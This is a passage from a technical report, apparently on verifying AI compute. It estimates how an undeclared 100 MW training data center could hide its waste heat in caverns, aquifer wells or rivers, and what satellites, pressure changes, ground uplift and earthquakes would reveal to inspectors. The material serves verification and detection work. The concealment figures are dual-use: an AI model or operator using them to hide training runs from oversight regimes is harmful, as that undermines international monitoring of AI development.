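Crews removed 690,000 tons of rock from Cheyenne Mountain, according to Route Fifty, which corresponds to a void of roughly 240,000 cubic meters. Chavana says in *Airmen operate America's fortress* that the excavation took 367 days. Water for the full reference case would need about twenty times that volume, and digging the space might itself attract attention.

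Storing a few hours of heat is realistic at any of the three sizes, and a day's worth takes less space than the Cheyenne excavation even at 300 MW. Storing a week's heat at 100 MW would be a major project, one and a half times the size of Cheyenne Mountain, but much smaller than the store Vantaa Energy is attempting to build. A month at 100 MW would need more space than the largest cavern store now planned, and 90 days would need four times the space of that store. The Geological Survey of Finland's *Seasonal Storage of Thermal Energy to Improve the Sustainability of Europe's Energy* notes that there are still few large heat stores, and that high investment costs and financial risk are often obstacles to building them.

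For a smaller run, such as 90 days at 10 MW, a site could store all the heat in less than half the volume planned at Vantaa. The 32 GWh of heat from the Llama 3 training run would just fit in Vantaa's three caverns if the water warmed by 40 °C. A state willing to dig on that scale could therefore have stored all the heat from a leading 2024 training run until the run ended.

An old mine could also change the estimate, because the operator wouldn't have to excavate the space. The reference case would need the walls of a worked-out limestone mine of about 2 square kilometers. If flooded, that mine would hold several million cubic meters of water. The operator would still have to seal it, keep the computers dry and find enough cold water to fill it.

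### Emptying the store

A full store has to cool down before it can take in more heat. A large cavern loses heat slowly, which is why Vantaa Energy can plan to keep summer heat for the winter, when it will release the heat into the city's heating pipes. A hidden data center with a store of 4.7 million cubic meters at 50 °C would have to drain the water or cool it some other way.

Under the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual, operators must keep the heat sink full and at its design temperature at all times, because cooling it takes longer than most attack warnings would allow. The Department of the Army manual calls for a surface cooling tower large enough to keep the sink ready. Garg notes that even unused ice needs regular support from the surface to remove the heat that leaks in from the surrounding ground.

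Refreezing 2.3 million tonnes of meltwater sends even more heat outside, because the refrigeration plant has to reject both the 216 GWh that melted the ice and the energy it uses to run. If the plant moves four joules of heat for every joule of electricity, it uses 54 GWh and rejects 270 GWh in total, a quarter more than the computers produced.

Storing the heat changes when it comes out and how fast. If the operator ran the computers for 90 days and spent the other 275 days of the year emptying the store, the site would release an average of 33 MW from a water store, or 41 MW from refreezing ice, instead of 100 MW. The heat would be harder to detect, but an observer would have three times as long to look for it. A smaller store could hold the heat back for only a few days at a time. An inspector could then conclude little from one cool day, but several cool weeks in a row would be strong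 evidence against a 100 MW load.

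## Sending the heat into aquifers and deep wells

An aquifer is a layer of sand, gravel or porous rock that holds water and lets it flow. Pumping water through one can move heat hundreds of meters in the time that conduction through solid rock moves it three meters. The water is already there between the grains, so nobody has to dig a cavern to hold it.

### How pumped water carries heat

The operator draws groundwater from one well, warms it in a heat exchanger and pushes it down another. If the water warms by 20 °C, for instance from 10 to 30 °C, the reference case needs a flow of

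100 × 10⁶ W ÷ (4.2 × 10⁶ J/m³·K × 20 K) ≈ 1.2 m³ per second.

Over 90 days, 9.3 million cubic meters pass through the heat exchangers. The returned water spreads out from the well and warms a roughly cylindrical body of ground. Bloemendal and Hartog (2018), in *Analysis of the impact of storage conditions on the thermal recovery efficiency*, give its radius as

R = √(c_w V / (c_aq π L)),

where V is the volume of water returned, L the length of the well's perforated section (here the full thickness of the aquifer), and c_w and c_aq the heat capacities of water and of water-filled sand, 4.2 and 2.8 MJ/m³·K. In an aquifer 50 meters thick, the reference case warms a cylinder about 300 meters in radius. In an aquifer 180 meters thick, the upper end of the range at the Dutch sites they studied, the radius would be about 160 meters.

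The warm front moves more slowly than the water because the water has to heat the sand grains it passes. In a cubic meter of typical aquifer, 30% of the volume is water and the rest is grains. Warming the whole cubic meter by one degree takes 2.8 megajoules, of which 1.26, or 45%, goes into the water. The front therefore advances at about 45% of the water's speed, which Bloemendal and Hartog round to half. By the end of the run, the returned water has spread about 440 meters from the well, but the heat has reached only 300 meters. The returned water beyond the heat has cooled back to the aquifer's natural temperature. A thermometer in a borehole 400 meters from the well would show no warming, though the water's chemistry might have changed.

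Conduction blurs the edge of the warm zone only slightly. Bloemendal and Hartog calculate that it moves heat about 7 meters in half a year.

### Paired wells and one-way wells

With paired wells, the operator returns as much water as he takes. Pressure rises around the return well and falls around the supply well, and at a distance the two changes largely cancel. The weakness of the arrangement is that the warm water eventually reaches the supply well, an event called thermal breakthrough. *A Novel Coupled bES-FEM Formulation with SUPG stabilization for Thermo-Hydro-Mechanical Analysis* (2024), a computer model of such a pair, counts breakthrough from the moment the supply well warms by 0.1 °C. Heat arrives first along the straight line between the wells. Adding up its travel time along that line gives

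t = (π/3) (c_aq / c_w) (L D² / Q),

where D is the distance between the wells and Q the flow. For 90 days at 1.2 cubic meters a second in the 50-meter aquifer, D must be at least 515 meters. Dutch permits require a separation of three thermal radii. Here that is about 900 meters, which would delay breakthrough for about nine months. Natural groundwater flowing toward the supply well would shorten these times.

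With one-way disposal, the operator injects water from another source, such as a river or a different aquifer, and doesn't pump it back out. This avoids breakthrough but adds 9.3 million cubic meters of water to the aquifer, so the pressure rises over a wide area. An aquifer under a clay cap might be 50 meters thick, with a hydraulic conductivity (a measure of how easily water flows through the ground) of 25 meters a day and a storage coefficient of 0.0001, which is typical of such aquifers. There, 90 days of one-way injection would raise the water pressure 5 kilometers away by the equivalent of about 30 meters of water, or three atmospheres. With paired wells 900 meters apart, the change at that distance would be at most about 2 meters. An operator could also release the warmed groundwater into a river, which avoids the pressure rise but puts all the heat at the surface.

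### How many wells

A single well can't take 1.2 cubic meters a second, or 4,300 cubic meters an hour. Bloemendal and Hartog's simulations, based on Dutch practice, used flows of 8 to 200 cubic meters an hour. Deeper wells don't always take more. *Global application, performance and risk analysis of Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage (ATES)* (Fleuchaus, 2020) lists a district-heating store at Neubrandenburg, Germany, with two wells 1,200 meters deep and a maximum flow of 100 cubic meters an hour. It also mentions a planned store for the carmaker BMW, in limestone 500 meters down, designed for 280 cubic meters an hour. Geothermal heating plants generally pump from about a hundred to several hundred cubic meters an hour per well. Four large wastewater disposal wells in Oklahoma averaged about 220 each, according to the volumes they reported to the state regulator.

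The reference case would therefore need between 16 and 43 return wells, and the same number of supply wells if the operator pairs them. The table uses 200 cubic meters an hour and an aquifer 50 meters thick.

| Heat rate | Flow at a 20 °C rise | Water returned in 90 days | Radius of warm zone | Return wells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 0.12 m³ per second | 0.93 million m³ | 95 m | 3 |
| **100 MW** | **1.2 m³ per second** | **9.3 million m³** | **300 m** | **22** |
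| 300 MW | 3.6 m³ per second | 28 million m³ | 515 m | 65 |

The pumps need little power. Pumping 1.2 cubic meters of water a second against 50 meters of head takes less than 1 MW, even with ordinary losses.

Hotter return water would reduce the number of wells. If the groundwater warmed by 40 °C, half the flow would be enough. But hot water rises, and *Heat losses in ATES systems* reports that above 50 °C this can greatly increase the heat lost from a store. That loss is not a problem for an operator who only wants to get rid of heat, but the hot water also collects at the top of the aquifer, where it spreads further than the cylinder formula predicts and can reach the supply wells sooner.

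### The largest systems in operation

Thousands of buildings already exchange heat with aquifers, mostly in the Netherlands. Fleuchaus counted more than 2,800 systems worldwide, of which 85% are Dutch and 99% store water below 25 °C. They usually pump water in one direction in summer to cool a building and in the opposite direction in winter to heat it. The largest system in his survey serves the technical university in Eindhoven.

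| System | Wells | Maximum flow | Stated capacity | Heat the same flow would carry at a 20 °C rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven university, 2002 | 36 | 3,000 m³ per hour | 20 MW | 70 MW |
| Amsterdam district heating, 2015 | 7 | 1,100 m³ per hour | 20 MW | 26 MW |
| Arlanda airport, Stockholm, 2009 | 11 | 720 m³ per hour | 10 MW | 17 MW |
| Amsterdam district heating, 2000 | 4 | 500 m³ per hour | 8.3 MW | 12 MW |

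The largest working system, at Eindhoven, has between a fifth and a third of the capacity that the reference case needs, since Fleuchaus gives 20 MW in one place and 30 MW in another. Its flow is about 70% of what the reference case needs, but its water changes temperature by only 6 to 9 °C because it exchanges heat with offices and laboratories instead of chips that return coolant at 55 °C.

Among the Dutch systems that Bloemendal and Hartog examined, the largest permits allow 5 million cubic meters of water a year. The reference case would pump almost twice that in 90 days. Fleuchaus found that 73 monitored Dutch systems store only about half of what their licenses allow. He estimates that all the world's systems supply more than 2.5 terawatt-hours of heat and cold a year, and the reference case would add about 9% to that in three months. A 10 MW data center would need about 0.9 million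 cubic meters of water, less than a fifth of the 5 million that the largest Dutch permits allow.

Nobody appears to have cooled a large AI data center this way, though several groups have modeled it. In *NLR analysis identifies reservoir thermal energy storage as a solution*, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, describes a design that uses four wells 275 meters deep to cool a 5 MW data center for 20 years. At the same ratio, 100 MW would take 80 wells. The laboratory's researchers have since modeled 12 data centers in Arizona and Virginia. Bersine (2026), in *Computing Facilities Can Save Big and Keep Cool by Looking Underground*, reports that underground cold storage could cut the yearly electricity cost of cooling a 1-gigawatt site in Virginia by 70%, or about $20 million. The research program still aims to carry out commercial-scale demonstrations.

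In these designs, the operator chills the ground with winter air, cool nights or spare chiller capacity and draws on that cold at peak hours. *New research points to groundwater as tool for cooling data centers* (2026), from NGWA, the US groundwater industry's association, describes a similar proposal by Stumpf and Lin of the University of Illinois to store summer heat for use in winter and winter cold for the following summer. Much of the heat still ends up in the air through equipment at the surface, so the aquifer is not a hidden heat sink. Like the cavern reservoirs described earlier, it only changes when the heat comes out. If the operator never chills the ground again, the warm zone keeps growing. At 100 MW, it would reach a radius of about 600 meters after a year.

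### What the ground has to provide

Suitable aquifers are common. Fleuchaus cites estimates that they lie under about 60% of the land area of the United States, and that about 65% of the world's population lives in areas with medium or high suitability for aquifer storage. But sites that suit aquifer wells tend to be poor places for caverns. Engineers prefer to dig large halls in strong, dry rock such as granite. Water moves through such rock thousands of times more slowly than through sand, unless fractures carry it. A data center inside a mountain might have to pipe its warm water to a gravel-filled valley nearby, and the pipe would need to be almost a meter wide to carry 1.2 cubic meters a second.

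Pressure limits how close together the operator can place the wells. If 22 return wells stood within 150 meters of one another in the aquifer described above, with the supply wells 900 meters away, the pressure in the middle of the group would rise by about 30 meters of water. Where the clay cap lies only 50 meters down, that may crack it, and the warm water could escape upward. The rise is inversely proportional to the aquifer's conductivity, which ranges from 5 to 45 meters a day at the Dutch sites. At 5 meters a day, the pressure would rise by about 150 meters of water, which a shallow aquifer couldn't withstand.

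Return wells also clog. Fine particles, gas bubbles, bacteria and precipitated minerals block the pores around the well, so the same flow needs more and more pressure. Clogging and mineral scale were so common in early aquifer stores that Fleuchaus ranks them first among the problems, ahead of corrosion, breakthrough and swelling clay. Research in the 1980s and 1990s showed that careful site investigation and design can prevent most of these failures, at least below about 40 °C. Warmer water causes more trouble because some minerals precipitate as it heats up. Fleuchaus knew of only five high-temperature stores operating worldwide. For a 90-day run, clogging is probably a nuisance that calls for spare wells and some cleaning. A site that ran for years would need regular maintenance at the wellheads.

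Workers would not be hard to find. The Illinois News Bureau notes that the oil, gas and water-well industries already have the drilling skills.

### Earthquakes at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal

Deep one-way disposal can trigger earthquakes, a well-documented side effect. Rock several kilometers down often contains faults that are already close to slipping. Water under pressure pushes the two sides of a fault apart, which reduces the friction that holds it in place.

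The U.S. Army made chemical weapons at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, northeast of Denver, and in 1961 it drilled a well there to dispose of contaminated wastewater. The well was 3,671 meters deep, according to the Colorado Geological Survey's *Case Study*, and ended in fractured basement rock. The Army began injecting in March 1962. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that the first earthquake came on April 24 and that instruments had recorded 190 by the end of December.

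*Denver area earthquakes and the Rocky Mountain Arsenal disposal well* later reported 710 earthquakes since the start of injection. Most had their epicenters within 5 miles (8 kilometers) of the well, and they came more often when the Army injected more fluid at higher pressure. By the end of 1967 there had been more than 1,500. The largest was in August 1967, and one of magnitude 5.2 came in November, more than a year after injection stopped. The earthquakes continued into 1968. When the U.S. Geological Survey pumped fluid back out of the well as a test that year, it recommended delaying the next phase until a burst of earthquakes died down, according to the agency's *Seismic activity during the 1968 test pumping at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal*.

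Most injection wells do not cause earthquakes. *Sharp increase in central Oklahoma seismicity 2009-2014 induced by massive wastewater injection* (Keranen, Abers and colleagues, 2014) reports that thousands of disposal wells may operate without them, but that four of the largest in Oklahoma likely caused 20% of all seismic activity in the central United States from 2008 to 2013. In the paper's model, the increase in pressure spread as far as 35 kilometers from the wells, and earthquakes began where it reached about 0.07 megapascals, equivalent to 7 meters of water. The four wells together took in about 4 million barrels (640,000 cubic meters) a month, about a fifth of what the operator in the reference case would inject if it sent all the water down one-way wells.

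Whether injection causes earthquakes depends on whether the pressure reaches a fault that is ready to slip. Paired wells in shallow sand are very unlikely to cause any, so a lack of earthquakes is little evidence that nobody is injecting. A new cluster of earthquakes where no oil company or geothermal plant is injecting would be a strong reason to look closer.

### Traces that appear within months

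The wells would be drilled before any computer runs. Drilling forty or more wells, each with a rig, casing pipe and a pit or tank for drilling mud, is a visible construction project that could last many months, and so is digging the trench for the pipe that connects them. Water utilities, farmers and oil companies also drill well fields, so images of the rigs alone would not identify the purpose. A field of wells with no town, farm or factory to use the water would stand out.

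Once pumping starts, pressure spreads much faster than heat. In an aquifer under a clay cap, the water level in boreholes several kilometers away can change within a day. An inspector with access to nearby wells could notice the change long before any water warmed. The change fades quickly with distance, however, if the site pairs its extraction wells with injection wells. In an aquifer with no cap, the pressure change might travel only a kilometer or two during the whole run.

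The ground may also rise slightly. Higher water pressure pushes the grains apart, and the land lifts by roughly the pressure rise, in meters of water, times the part of the storage coefficient that comes from the sand itself. A pressure rise of 30 meters of water would lift the land by up to about 3 millimeters in firm sand and perhaps 3 centimeters in softer sediment. Heat adds to the lift. Fifty meters of sand that warms by 20 °C expands upward by about a centimeter, or somewhat more because the surrounding ground keeps it from expanding sideways. With paired wells, the land over the supply wells would meanwhile sink a little.

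Radar satellites can measure movements this small by comparing radio waves reflected from the ground on repeated passes. If the ground has risen between passes, the wave travels a shorter distance and returns at a different point in its cycle. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use a wavelength of about 5.6 centimeters, so a rise of 2.8 centimeters toward the satellite shifts the wave by one full cycle. By combining many images, analysts can detect movements of less than a centimeter over buildings and bare ground. Crops, forest and snow make the comparison unreliable, and moist air can produce a false reading of a centimeter or more. The reference case would therefore be near the limit of detection in farmland and easier to find in a desert. The satellites also detect many ordinary cases of land sinking and rising as farmers and cities pump groundwater and let it recover.

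Earthquakes, if they come, may arrive within weeks, as they did near Denver, or after years of injection.

### Traces that take years

Warm ground above the wells is the slowest trace to appear. If the warm zone lies under 50 meters of cover, peak heat takes more than a decade to reach the surface by conduction.

How soon a spring warms depends on the rock. Natural groundwater at the Dutch sites moves 3 to 100 meters a year, and heat follows at about half that speed. If a spring lies a kilometer from the return wells, the edge of the warm zone still has 700 meters to travel when the computers stop. That would take about 15 years in the fastest of those aquifers, and more than two centuries where the water moves 6 meters a year. In cavernous limestone, though, water can run through open channels and cover hundreds of meters in a day. A spring fed by such channels could warm while the computers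 are still running, so an inspector would have good reason to measure springs in limestone country.

The altered temperature lasts long after pumping ends and can be measured in a borehole. At the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, injected wastewater cooled the deep rock, and the cool zone was still there about two years after the last injection. An inspector who suspected a past run could drill into the aquifer years later and find warm water within a few hundred meters of the return wells, unless the operator had pumped it out again.

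## What thermal satellites can and cannot detect

Warm ground, warm water and hot equipment give off more infrared radiation than cooler surroundings, and satellites have measured that radiation for decades. Whether an image reveals a hidden site's warmth depends largely on how big the warm area is compared with one pixel.

### How a satellite infers temperature

Every surface radiates, and the power from each square meter rises steeply with temperature:

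S = εσT⁴.

T is the absolute temperature in kelvins, and σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²·K⁴. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of the theoretical maximum that a material emits, usually between 0.85 and 1 for anything other than bare metal. Ground at 10 °C emits up to about 365 watts per square meter, and each extra degree adds about 5 watts.

Objects cooler than 100 °C radiate mainly at wavelengths longer than 8 micrometers, explain Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, and the atmosphere lets much of the radiation between 8 and 14 micrometers through. Most thermal satellites measure in this window. The sensor records radiance, L, which is the power arriving from one direction in a band of wavelengths, and software works backward to a temperature. For Landsat 5, an American satellite launched in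 1984, Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, used

T = K₂ / ln(K₁/L + 1),

where K₁ and K₂ are calibration constants for the sensor. Landsat 5 stored each reading as a whole number from 0 to 255. With Bernstein's constants, one step in that number corresponds to about 0.4 °C for a surface at 27 °C and 0.5 °C for one at freezing point, so a single pixel could not register anything finer.

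The calculated temperature can still be wrong by several degrees. Water vapor absorbs some of the surface's radiation and adds some of its own, and a wrong guess about emissivity also shifts the result. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that two surfaces at the same temperature appear 1 °C apart if their emissivities differ by 1.3%. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of heat in cities, assumes Landsat's surface temperatures are accurate to about 3 °C. A sensor's temperature sensitivity, the smallest difference it can register, is a much smaller figure because most of these errors affect neighboring pixels equally.

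### How a large pixel hides a small hot object

A thermal pixel records the average radiation from everything inside it. If a hot object of area A sits in a pixel of area A_p, the pixel looks warmer than its neighbors by approximately

ΔT = (A / A_p)(T − T_b),

where T is the object's temperature and T_b is that of the background. The object registers only if ΔT exceeds the sensor's sensitivity.

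A ventilation building above a buried data center might have a roof 20 meters square that is 15 °C warmer than the ground around it. Landsat 8's thermal pixels are 100 meters across, so the roof would fill 4% of a pixel and raise its measured temperature by 0.6 °C. If the roof were centered on the corner where four pixels meet, it would raise each by only 0.15 °C. A plowed field, a road and a wood often differ by more than that, so an analyst would have no reason to notice the building. A sensor with 1-kilometer pixels would measure a difference of 0.006 °C. At a sampling distance of 3.5 meters, the roof would cover about 33 pixels, and those in its interior would show nearly the full 15 °C.

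A roof's temperature is also a poor measure of the heat produced below it. Radiation removes about 6 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, according to Zhang and von Hippel, and still air removes about 10 more, according to Bernstein. At those rates, the example roof sheds about 100 kilowatts, a thousandth of the reference case's 100 MW. Shedding all 100 MW this way would take about 0.4 square kilometers of surface at 15 °C above its surroundings. That area would fill more than 40 Landsat pixels, and an analyst could hardly miss it. A buried site would more likely release its heat in water or moving air, and a satellite would have to detect that heat where it emerges.

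### Cloud, sun, wind and timing

Thermal infrared does not pass through cloud, so on an overcast day a satellite's sensor records the temperature of the cloud tops. Bernstein searched an archive covering 1988 to 1998 for Landsat images of one site in southern Ohio and found about 200. After he rejected images that were more than 20% cloud, had corrupted data or lacked a preview, 50 remained, or about five a year.

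The sun warms roofs and dry soil faster than wet ground, so a daytime image contains many warm patches not caused by machinery. Bernstein estimates that by about 9:45 in the morning, when Landsat 5 passed over, sunlight could add 10 to 15 °C to the contrast between a large roof and its surroundings. Images taken in the hours before dawn avoid most of this effect. Wind reduces the contrast, and a steady wind of 6.7 meters a second could cool the same roofs by about 15 °C.

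Each satellite also records a site only for a moment at each pass, so it can easily miss an event that lasts a day or two, but a training run gives off heat for weeks or months. Analysts can combine several clear images of the same place, which reduces random error by a factor of the square root of the number of images. A spot that stays warm as the weather changes is much better evidence than a warm pixel in a single image.

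### Which sensors still work

| Sensor | Pixel or sampling distance | Temperature sensitivity | Time between passes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 5 | 120 m | 0.5–1 °C | 16 days | Retired |
| Landsat 7 | 60 m | 0.5–1 °C | 16 days | Retired |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 0.4 °C (design limit) | 16 days each, 8 together | Working |
| ASTER | 90 m | 0.2 °C | 16 days | Thermal sensor off for good |
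| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 0.3 °C (design limit) | Irregular, often a few days | Working |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Not stated | Several passes a week | Working |

ASTER, the most sensitive instrument in the Zhang and von Hippel comparison, no longer collects thermal data. This joint American and Japanese imager on the Terra satellite lost several months of thermal data after a power unit failed in November 2024. Its operators shut down the thermal sensor permanently on January 16, 2026, because Terra is short of power, according to NASA's *Terra ASTER's TIR Instrument Permanently Turned Off; VNIR Data Collection Resumes* (2026).

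Landsat 8 and 9 are now the main free source of thermal images. Together they produce nearly 1,500 images a day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat Next on the Horizon*. ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, collects more than 230 scenes a day, according to NASA JPL's *ECOSTRESS April/May Community Updates Digest* (2026). The station's orbit drifts, so ECOSTRESS passes over a place at different times of day and night, which helps to separate the sun's effect from a site's own heat. It covers only latitudes between 52°N and 52°S, which excludes most of Russia.

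The British company SatVu owns the thermal satellite HotSat-2, which went into orbit on March 30, 2026. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service in late June. Its predecessor, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, compares HotSat-2 with Landsat: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building."

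The headline of that article is misleading, because infrared doesn't pass through walls. A thermal camera measures the outside of a building, so it can detect equipment inside only if the equipment warms the roof or walls. Rock hides equipment far better than a roof does. The ground above a hall 100 meters down would warm only after decades, and too slightly for any sensor in the table to detect.

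HotSat-2 photographs places that customers request, while Landsat covers a strip 185 kilometers wide on every pass. An inspector without a list of suspect locations would have to start with Landsat's coarse images, which don't show small hot objects. More fine-grained coverage may come. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) reports plans for ten SatVu satellites and up to 20 passes a day. Hydrosat (2026) has announced Osiris, a constellation with daily coverage, and Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026) describes a second Hydrosat program for government surveillance. Kuthunur's *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space* (2026) reports that the startup wants to sell temperature data in near real time. HotSat-1 stopped working early, so these systems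 may not deliver the coverage their companies plan.

Governments may already have better instruments. Zhang and von Hippel cite reports that American KH-12 spy satellites resolve 10 centimeters in visible light. If their infrared sensors share the same optics, the infrared resolution could be about 2 meters, because the wavelength is about 20 times longer than that of visible light. The National reports that the United States shares such images only with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

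### Contrast or absolute temperature

HotSat-2 achieves its fine detail partly by measuring shorter waves. SatVu's *Unlocking Hidden Insights* (2025) gives its band as 3.7 to 5 micrometers, in the mid-wave infrared. Teague and colleagues argue that the satellite therefore can't measure the absolute temperature of the sea surface. That measurement requires correcting for water vapor with two channels, near 11 and 12 micrometers. Vapor absorbs more in one channel than in the other, so the difference between their readings indicates how much vapor is in the way. The satellites that oceanographers use to measure sea surface temperature have much larger pixels.

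Zhang and von Hippel, however, note that inspectors usually need only the temperature difference between an object and its surroundings. The two claims are compatible, but the second matters more for finding a warm spot. The air above two neighboring patches of water is almost identical, so vapor shifts both readings by nearly the same amount. Vapor also weakens the contrast somewhat, but if the air lets 80% of the radiation through, water that is 5 °C warmer than its surroundings still appears about 4 °C warmer, which is easy to see.

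Absolute temperature matters when an analyst compares images from different days, or when the warmth fades so gradually that the image shows no edge. In the first case, unheated water or ground in the same image can often serve as a reference. In the second, a satellite with large pixels and a careful correction for water vapor may do better than HotSat-2.

Neither sensor would be much help in detecting the data center that Teague and colleagues consider, which would sit on the seabed in a moving current. The current would dilute the heat, and they estimate that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. This estimate does not apply to warm water from a pipe at the surface.

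Mid-wave measurements are also less reliable in daylight, because sunlight contains a good deal of mid-wave radiation and surfaces reflect part of it. At noon, a surface that reflects 10% of it looks roughly 5 °C warmer than it is, while the same reflection between 8 and 14 micrometers adds less than a tenth of a degree. The World Meteorological Organization's catalog entry *Satellite* lists a local crossing time of noon for HotSat-2, so its other pass comes around midnight, and the night images should be more reliable.

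Hot equipment stands out in the mid-wave band. A surface at 55 °C, as hot as returning server coolant, gives off about four and a half times as much mid-wave radiation as one at 10 °C, but less than twice as much radiation at 11 micrometers.

### What Landsat recorded at uranium plants

Uranium enrichment plants illustrate these limits because analysts know roughly how much power they use. A gaseous diffusion plant pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and, like a data center, turns nearly all its electricity into heat. A centrifuge plant does the same enrichment with about a tenth of the electricity.

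| Plant | Satellite and date | Main building | Power use per m² of building | What the thermal image showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio (diffusion) | Landsat 5, February 1991 | Three halls of 11–13 hectares | about 2.6 kW | Roofs warm but blurred |
| Portsmouth, Ohio (diffusion) | Landsat 5, March 1994 | The same | about 2.6 kW | Roofs clearly warm |
| Lanzhou, China (diffusion) | Landsat 5, February 1989 | 600 by 60 m | up to 2.4 kW | Nothing |
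| Almelo, Netherlands (centrifuge) | Landsat 5, July 1992 | 120 by 120 m | 0.15–0.46 kW | Nothing convincing |
| Jinkouhe, China (diffusion) | Landsat 8, published 2015 | Two long halls | Unknown | Halls warmer than surroundings |

Portsmouth typically drew about 1,000 MW, ten times the reference case. Bernstein measured the middle of each roof to avoid the pixels at the edges. On the calm morning of March 12, 1994, the three roofs were 18 to 22 °C warmer than the scene average. On February 16, 1991, in colder and windier weather, they were only 11 to 12 °C warmer, and the building edges were less distinct.

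Bernstein's model attributes 14 °C of the 1994 difference to the machinery inside and about 5 °C to sunlight. He had no image of the plant with everything switched off, but by 1994 the operator had shut down 85 to 90% of the enrichment stages in one of the three halls. That hall's roof was 4 °C cooler than the warmest hall's, compared with less than 1 °C in 1991, though he calculates that the way the supplier processed the pixels could account for about half of that gap. The mostly idle hall was still 18 °C warmer than the landscape. A warm roof in a morning image is therefore weak evidence that the machines beneath it are running at full power.

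Lanzhou is the closest match to the reference case, because Zhang and von Hippel estimate that the plant drew about 86 MW at its final capacity. Its main building was half as wide as a Landsat 5 pixel, so the temperature difference between roof and ground had to be two to four times larger to register than if the roof had filled a pixel. A Landsat 5 image of February 3, 1989, showed no warmth at the site. The plant may have been idle, since China had stopped making weapon-grade uranium there in 1987, or it may have been running with a signal too weak for the sensor. Bernstein expects the roof of an operating diffusion plant to be 10 to 15 °C warmer than the ground in most conditions. With that difference, a pixel only a quarter covered by the roof would have appeared 2.5 to 4 °C warmer than the ground. This slightly favors the idle explanation, although a stiff wind or an uneven winter landscape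 could have hidden such a difference.

At Almelo, a weak signal is the likelier explanation. Zhang and von Hippel put the plant's heat at a few hundred watts per square meter, compared with about 70 for an ordinary American office building. Bhupendra Jasani and colleagues found no convincing warmth in their 1992 images of Almelo or a sister plant in Gronau, Germany. They thought it more likely that the roofs were too cool to detect than that both plants had stopped operating.

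The most recent of these cases is Jinkouhe. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant is hot!* (2015), the nonproliferation researcher Catherine Dill found that the plant's two halls appeared warm in Landsat 8 images and took this as a sign that it was still running. She had not yet calculated a temperature, and she noted that most nuclear facilities are not hot enough to appear. Landsat normally passes in midmorning, so sunlight may have produced part of the contrast, as it did at Portsmouth. Local press accounts and the absence of any visible work to convert the plant to centrifuges also support her conclusion.

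Bernstein suggested ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognizing a working plant. That is a warm building of 10 hectares for Landsat 8, or about 120 square meters, the floor area of a house, at HotSat-2's sampling distance. He concluded that thermal images like those available in 2001 could prompt an on-site inspection or reduce how often inspectors need to visit, but could not verify a plant's status on their own, partly because an operator could alter the temperature of a roof. Finer pixels remove the averaging problem but not the effects of wind, sunlight and emissivity.

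### A Texas data center from orbit

The closest thing to a direct test on computers is an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, one of the largest in the United States. SatVu (2025), the satellite's operator, says the image shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active and which were dormant. The claim comes from a press release meant to attract customers, which gives no temperatures or power estimate and doesn't mention any check against the site's records.

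The release also describes the image as near real time, but SatVu had no working satellite in December 2025. If the image came from HotSat-1, it was about two years old by then. Whatever the image's age, the sensor can plausibly tell a working chiller from an idle one at a sampling distance of 3.5 meters, since chillers and transformers are several meters across and run well above air temperature.

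SatVu's description of the image covers only outdoor equipment. A buried data center with its chillers on the surface would look much the same from a satellite, and the image could show roughly how much of the cooling was in use. If the operator removed the heat with water or through ventilation shafts instead, the satellite would have to detect the warm outflow.

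## Warm water in rivers, lakes and the sea

Rivers and the sea do not have the same limits as rock and storage, because cold water keeps arriving. In once-through cooling, pumps draw water from a river, lake or sea, heat exchangers warm it, and a pipe or canal returns it. Many power stations work this way. The drawback for an undeclared data center is that all the heat enters open water, where it forms a thermal plume, a body of warmer water that spreads from the outfall.

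### Dilution in a river

If heat arriving at a rate P mixes completely into a river with a flow of Q cubic meters per second, the river warms by

ΔT = P / (ρ c Q),

where ρc is again the heat capacity of water. For the reference case and a flow of 120 cubic meters per second, about twice the average flow of the Thames above London, this gives

100 × 10⁶ ÷ (4.18 × 10⁶ × 120) ≈ 0.2 °C.

The table gives the flow that would keep the fully mixed warming down to a given value.

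| Heat rate | Flow for 0.2 °C | Flow for 0.4 °C | Flow for 1 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 12 m³ per second | 6 m³ per second | 2.4 m³ per second |
| **100 MW** | **120 m³ per second** | **60 m³ per second** | **24 m³ per second** |
| 300 MW | 360 m³ per second | 180 m³ per second | 72 m³ per second |

Zhang and von Hippel made the same calculation for nuclear reactors. If cooling water warms by 15 °C, a gigawatt of heat requires 16 cubic meters of water per second. Reducing the rise to 0.2 °C requires a 75-fold dilution, or 1,200 cubic meters per second. They chose 0.2 °C to match ASTER, whose thermal sensor no longer works. Half that flow would be enough to stay below Landsat 8's 0.4 °C. They noted that a reactor of only 30 MW could produce enough plutonium for one weapon a year, and that many rivers could conceal its heat. The reference case releases more than three times as much heat.

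### Why the plume is warmer than the average

Mixing takes distance. Turbulence carries heat from the surface to the bed of a shallow river quickly, but it takes much longer to carry it from one bank to the other. River engineers estimate the distance at which a discharge from one bank has spread evenly across the river as

L ≈ 0.4 u W² / E,

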